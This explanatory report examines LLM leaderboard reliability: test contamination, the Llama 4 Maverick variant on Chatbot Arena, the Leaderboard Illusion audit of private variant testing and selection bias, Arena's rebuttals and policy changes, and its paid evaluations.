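Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025, about nine months after the revision. It said that the benchmarks were becoming obsolete as models' abilities changed, and that the ranking could encourage developers to improve in irrelevant directions. The suite, which any developer could enter for free, had to be completely replaced once and then closed within two years.

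### What scores cannot separate

A model may do worse on a fresh test because it memorised the old one. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k would look the same if the new problems were harder in some way nobody had controlled for, or if models had learned the old test's style of wording. The study of human solvers makes greater difficulty unlikely, though problems that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for language models.

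*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) traces inflated scores to both leaked test items and excessive training on the tested tasks. A rewritten test is good at exposing leaks but can miss excessive training entirely, because training on a task also raises scores on new items.

Access to the training data would settle some of these cases. *Excess Separability* proposes checking its method on OLMo, a language model whose training text is public and can be searched for the test questions. Most commercial developers don't allow such searches.

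Without such access, the best evidence of a leak is a model reciting test items, but a model's failure to recite them is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. None of the four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reproduced a complete item from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Their developers may have kept those problems out of the training data, or the models may have learned from them without being able to repeat them word for word.

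## Observation of private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers rarely disclose how many versions of a model they tried before choosing one to publish. Most of the evidence of private testing on Chatbot Arena comes from April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the leaderboard.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

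Llama 4 Maverick entered Chatbot Arena's ranking in second place. Meta had tuned the ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, for "conversationality", according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The version that people could download was different.

Meta had not hidden this completely. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the model's name included "Experimental" and that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta did not mention that the result might not hold for the downloadable version.

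LMArena released more than 2,000 battles for public review and added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to suit human preferences, and promised to update its rules. By 11 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

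Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 places. If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, the luckiest might score about 20 points too high. In Arena's November 2026 ranking, 20 points spanned about seven places near the top. Voters almost certainly preferred the experimental version.

Length and formatting don't explain much of the gap. Style control, which adjusts for them, moved the experimental model only from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The adjustment removes only their average effect and doesn't account for tone, so voters may still have been rewarding the model's manner more than its content.

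Meta therefore had a version that voters liked much better but released another one to the public. It may have had good reasons, such as the higher cost of running a chatty model and the difficulty of processing its answers with other software. But anyone who chose Maverick for its rank got a different version from the one that achieved it.

### How the auditors found private variants

Several of the auditors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The others came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. They explain, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), that they began the study after Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models. When they asked the organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several variants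 privately. Cohere had an interest in finding fault with the leaderboard, but it could also enter its own models and inspect the prompts they received.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Very little of that data covers private testing, because LMArena appears to have removed private models' battles before releasing its data. To find those models, the researchers ran a script that visited Chatbot Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025. The script asked both models who they were, then asked an easy question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. LMArena discards votes after a model reveals its identity, so the visits should not have affected the ranking.

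The script recorded 5,864 battles, in which the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and four that Cohere had entered for the study. They found none from academic laboratories. A smaller sample from the leaderboard for models that accept images contained 16 more from Meta, bringing its total to 43.

These counts rely on models' answers about their own identity, which can be wrong. LMArena was testing routers that forwarded prompts to other companies' models, and the routers' answers identified them as ChatGPT or a Google model. The researchers recognised and reassigned these routers, but they would have counted another company's model as Meta's if it was built on Llama and its answers still named Meta as its developer. They identified seven of Meta's 27 variants from fewer than five answers each, including two from a single answer.

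It is also unclear how many of the variants were candidates for the same release. The researchers note that Google's ten variants preceded its Gemma 3 model, but only one gave responses identifying it as Gemma. The others' responses indicated only that Google had trained them, so they may well have been versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind disputed some of the study's numbers, according to Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*.

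The true totals could also be higher. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, while the researchers' sample included six. Cohere may have entered some of the other three after March, but a script that samples 150 battles a day can easily miss a model. The sample also covers the weeks before a major Meta release, so it doesn't show how many variants Meta tests in an ordinary quarter.

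The researchers suspect that the practice was already common in 2024. A Google model took first place on 14 November that year, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Google model took the lead a day later. The researchers argue that nobody develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. That seems likely, though Google could also have held back one finished model until a rival took the lead.

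### Whether everyone could do it

Singh and colleagues described private testing of several variants as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It added that Cohere had tested two to three times as many unreleased models as xAI or OpenAI.

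Both accounts may be partly right. The policy on testing unreleased models was public, but in the same reply Arena promised to "explicitly state" in future that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests the text had not been clear. An old copy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, does contain such a sentence, but LMArena evidently edited that page later, since it mentions a rule that took effect in June 2025 while still giving the total number of votes as 800,000.

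Few people know that private testing is allowed, so the permission mostly helps those who already talk to the organisers. This could explain the absence of academic variants, but universities may also have had few unreleased models to test.

### The same model entered twice

In March 2025 the auditors entered Cohere's own models in Chatbot Arena to see how much a developer could gain from a second attempt. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers they were identical. They also entered two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which Cohere had rated as strong candidates for release in internal tests.

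| Models entered | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1069 | 1052 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1097 | 1059 | 9 |

Arena objected that the researchers had left out the margins of error. It gave the scores of the identical copies as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 +18/−22, and argued that the difference was statistical noise because these ranges overlap.

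The arithmetic supports Arena on this point. A margin of error is about two standard errors, so the two scores have standard errors of about 14 and 10 points, and the standard error of their difference is about 17. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by 14 points on average. The observed difference was 15 or 17 points, depending on whose figures one uses.

But the researchers knew that the copies were identical. They objected that a developer could publish the 1069 score and withdraw the 1052. The wider the margins of error, the more a developer gains by doing this. With a margin of ±20 points, the standard error is about ten points. By the selection-bias formula, the best of two identical models would then score about six points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high.

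The larger model's two variants differed by 38 points. If its margins of error were similar to the smaller model's, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Voters probably preferred one variant, even though Cohere's own tests had not clearly shown a difference between them. But these results cover only one pair of models from one company, and a developer with better variants could gain more or less than Cohere did.

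### A hundred points or eleven

The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing can raise a score. In the second version of their paper, the researchers wrote that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena countered that the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it would fall to zero as more votes arrived.

The figure of 100 comes from a simulation, not from Chatbot Arena data. The researchers drew the variants' scores from a bell curve centred on 1200 and recorded the highest. Arena said they had chosen the width of the curve arbitrarily, and the paper's figures support this. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of 65. An appendix says the same graph shows a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation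 of only 27, so the two descriptions can't both be right.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its abstract there and the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues omit both figures. The slides keep a different simulation, in which one developer submits several private variants and its competitor submits a single model. In the paper's account, the first developer's models are slightly worse on average, but its best one still ranks above the competitor's model.

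Arena's figure of 11 points is about right for identical variants. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. The researchers' appendix gives 18 points because it uses a common approximation that is too high for as few as 50 variants. The 14-point estimate ignores ties, which make results less variable and might explain why Arena's figure is lower.

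So the two sides nearly agree about identical variants. The researchers consider that case unrealistic, because developers normally test variants that differ in training data or settings. If the variants' true scores have standard deviation τ and measurement adds an error of standard deviation *s*, the best-scoring of 27 leads the average variant by

$$2.0\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

on average. A share *s*²/(τ² + *s*²) of that lead is luck, and the rest is a real difference in how much voters like the variants. The table applies this to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

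| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Lead over the average variant | Part due to real preference | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 40 | 81 | 79 | 2 |

The more the variants differ, the less luck matters and the more a developer gains by testing many of them. Cohere's two larger models suggest a standard deviation of very roughly 25 Arena points, though two models are weak evidence. If that figure is even roughly right, Arena's estimate accounts for less than half of the gain.

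### What fresh votes remove

Arena's main defence was that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so selection bias "quickly goes to zero". This is true of the part of the bias due to luck. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 private votes, and those votes continue to count, the error falls to about eight points after 2,000 new votes and to about one point after 30,000. The error is largest on the day of release, when journalists and customers are most likely to look at the ranking.

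New votes don't remove the rest of the gain, because new voters share the old voters' tastes. In its first public reply, LMArena said it published only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison found this disappointing, since a developer can test dozens of variants before choosing which to release. He asked for a note beside each top model with the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of the others.

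Arena later responded that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. The critics call using a benchmark this way overfitting.

Choosing the variant that scores best with voters is not overfitting in the strict sense, because a variant that voters really prefer will also win new votes. Whether it is gaming depends on what the ranking is supposed to measure. If a high rank means only that visitors to the site like a model's answers, a developer who picks the variant they like best has done nothing misleading, but customers and investors generally take a high rank to mean more. The auditors' experiment with training on Arena data and voters' long-standing preference for longer answers both give reason to doubt that a model that voters like more is always more useful.

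Llama 4 adds to that doubt, as does Willison's comparison of Chatbot Arena with OpenRouter, a service that sells companies access to many developers' models. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet processed more text on OpenRouter than any other model but ranked 20th on Chatbot Arena. The researcher Andrej Karpathy had proposed ranking models by OpenRouter usage instead, because its customers spend their own money and have reason to choose carefully. But price and habit also affect their choices, and one very large customer could change the ranking by switching models.

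### Who receives the prompts

A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt Chatbot Arena sends to it. When another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask LMArena for a sample of up to 20% of the prompts. Private variants bring in extra prompts, and in the auditors' experiment, Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

The auditors estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley.

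Arena disputed the researchers' figures for open models. The researchers had put open-source models at 8.8%, while Arena reported 40.9% for "Open Models". Most of the difference comes from how the terms were defined. The researchers reserved "open-source" for models with permissive licences and counted Llama, Gemma and others with more restrictive licences as "open-weight". The open-weight models had 29.7%, which brings the combined share to 38.5%, close to Arena's figure. Open models together had a substantial share, but it was spread over many developers.

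Access to recent prompts is useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. If 9% of next month's prompts resemble ones a developer has already seen, and training on those raises its model's win rate on the similar prompts by ten percentage points, the model's overall win rate would rise by 0.9 percentage points, or about six points on Arena's scale. This modest gain could move the model up a place or two if scores are close.

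### How often a model appears

The auditors also measured how often the site chose each model for a battle. They compared companies by the highest share of battles that any one of their models reached in a day, which was about 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

Comparing companies by their highest reading exaggerates the differences between them. A company with 20 models has more chances of an unusually high reading than a company with one, which is the same selection bias that the researchers criticise in the leaderboard. The highest readings also come from only 100 to 152 battles each. But noise could not plausibly turn equal rates into 34% and 3.3%.

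Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Under the policy LMArena published in May 2025, a new model has a sampling weight of 5 until it has 3,000 votes, each of the top ten models has a weight of 3, and most others have a weight of 1. The auditors counted 38 active public models that spring. If the site had picked both models in each battle in proportion to these weights, a single new model would have appeared in about 16% of battles, or fewer if there were other new models at the same time.

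The highest observed rates were twice what LMArena's rule implied. A private Google variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152 battles on 31 January 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 on 28 February. Either the rule was different at the time or LMArena did not follow it, so this part of the audit holds up fairly well. Extra battles directly give a company more data and make its model's score more precise, but they don't in themselves raise the score.

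### Models that stop appearing

Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, while LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. The researchers called the unlisted removals "silent deprecation" and complained that they mainly affected open models. The difference in rates is not large, with about 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. These percentages imply that about eleven more open models would have stayed active at the proprietary rate.

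Retiring some models can distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each language model has one fixed strength, but what people ask changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 had no chance to benefit from the later increase.

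The researchers simulated the effect of removing a model as the mix of tasks changed, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles mostly used the first kind, and the next 1,000 shifted to the second. When the researchers removed D after the first 1,000 battles, D ranked too low and B too high, because B kept its early wins over D and didn't face it in the later battles, where D would have had the advantage.

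In another simulation, the researchers restricted which of seven models could battle each other, and four of them ended up in the wrong order. The formula can compare two groups of models only if each group has won some battles against the other.

These simulations show how retiring models could corrupt a ranking, but they don't show that this has happened on Chatbot Arena. The simulated swing from 90% to 20% is far more extreme than a gradual change in the mix of languages, and the researchers did not find that the arena's real models had split into unconnected groups.

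### What Arena changed

The auditors made five recommendations, and LMArena updated its policy within a month. The table compares them.

| Recommendation | LMArena's policy of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants | Developers still receive private scores and may withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three per developer | No fixed limit, and an explicit statement that every developer may test several |
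| Retire the weakest 30% in each class of model | Earlier rules kept, based on newer versions and cheaper rivals |
| Choose the pairs whose votes would most reduce uncertainty | Fixed sampling weights |
| List every retired model | Public list from 15 June 2025 |

LMArena adopted the fifth recommendation but rejected the two that would have most reduced selective disclosure. It promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could recalculate the ranking. Models that never reached the leaderboard may appear in the released data as "anonymous", which makes it hard to count how many belonged to one company.

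LMArena introduced a warning label instead of a limit. If a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score is marked "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. A developer can avoid the label by testing exactly ten, but the top score among ten identical variants would still be about ten points too high after 3,000 votes each. Testing ten variants one month and ten the next would also seem to avoid the label.

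Arena later tightened its rules on what Meta had done. Its policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, requires developers who want a pre-release score to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model (Arena, 2026). They must also announce the early test and release the model within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another copy of Arena's policy, also requires developers to keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

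Under these rules, the experimental Maverick could not have kept second place while Meta distributed a different model. But a developer could still test 27 variants and comply with the rules, as long as it released the one with the highest score. It could even release a version tuned for conversation alongside its main model, if both were actually available.

### Paying customers

Arena's valuation nearly doubled in ten months to $3.1 billion in 2026, according to IT之家. Some of the companies competing on its public leaderboard also pay it for private evaluations, according to *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra counts more than 300 tests of unreleased models.

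According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, Arena answers that only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the official ranking. Sacra adds that favouring a client would damage Arena, because the public leaderboard is its most valuable asset.

Hidden names prevent voters from favouring a paying customer, but they do not affect the decisions Arena makes itself, such as how often to show a model, when to retire it, how much data to give its developer and which statistical corrections to apply to the default ranking. Arena has made some of these decisions easier to check, for instance by explaining scoring changes in a public changelog. There is no evidence that a payment has ever changed a model's rank.

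The more immediate conflict concerns private testing, because Arena earns money from evaluating unreleased models. Limiting each developer to three variants could reduce that revenue, as could publishing every private score. Willison's proposal to show the number of variants tested beside each score would not limit testing, but some developers might pay for fewer tests if the count were public.
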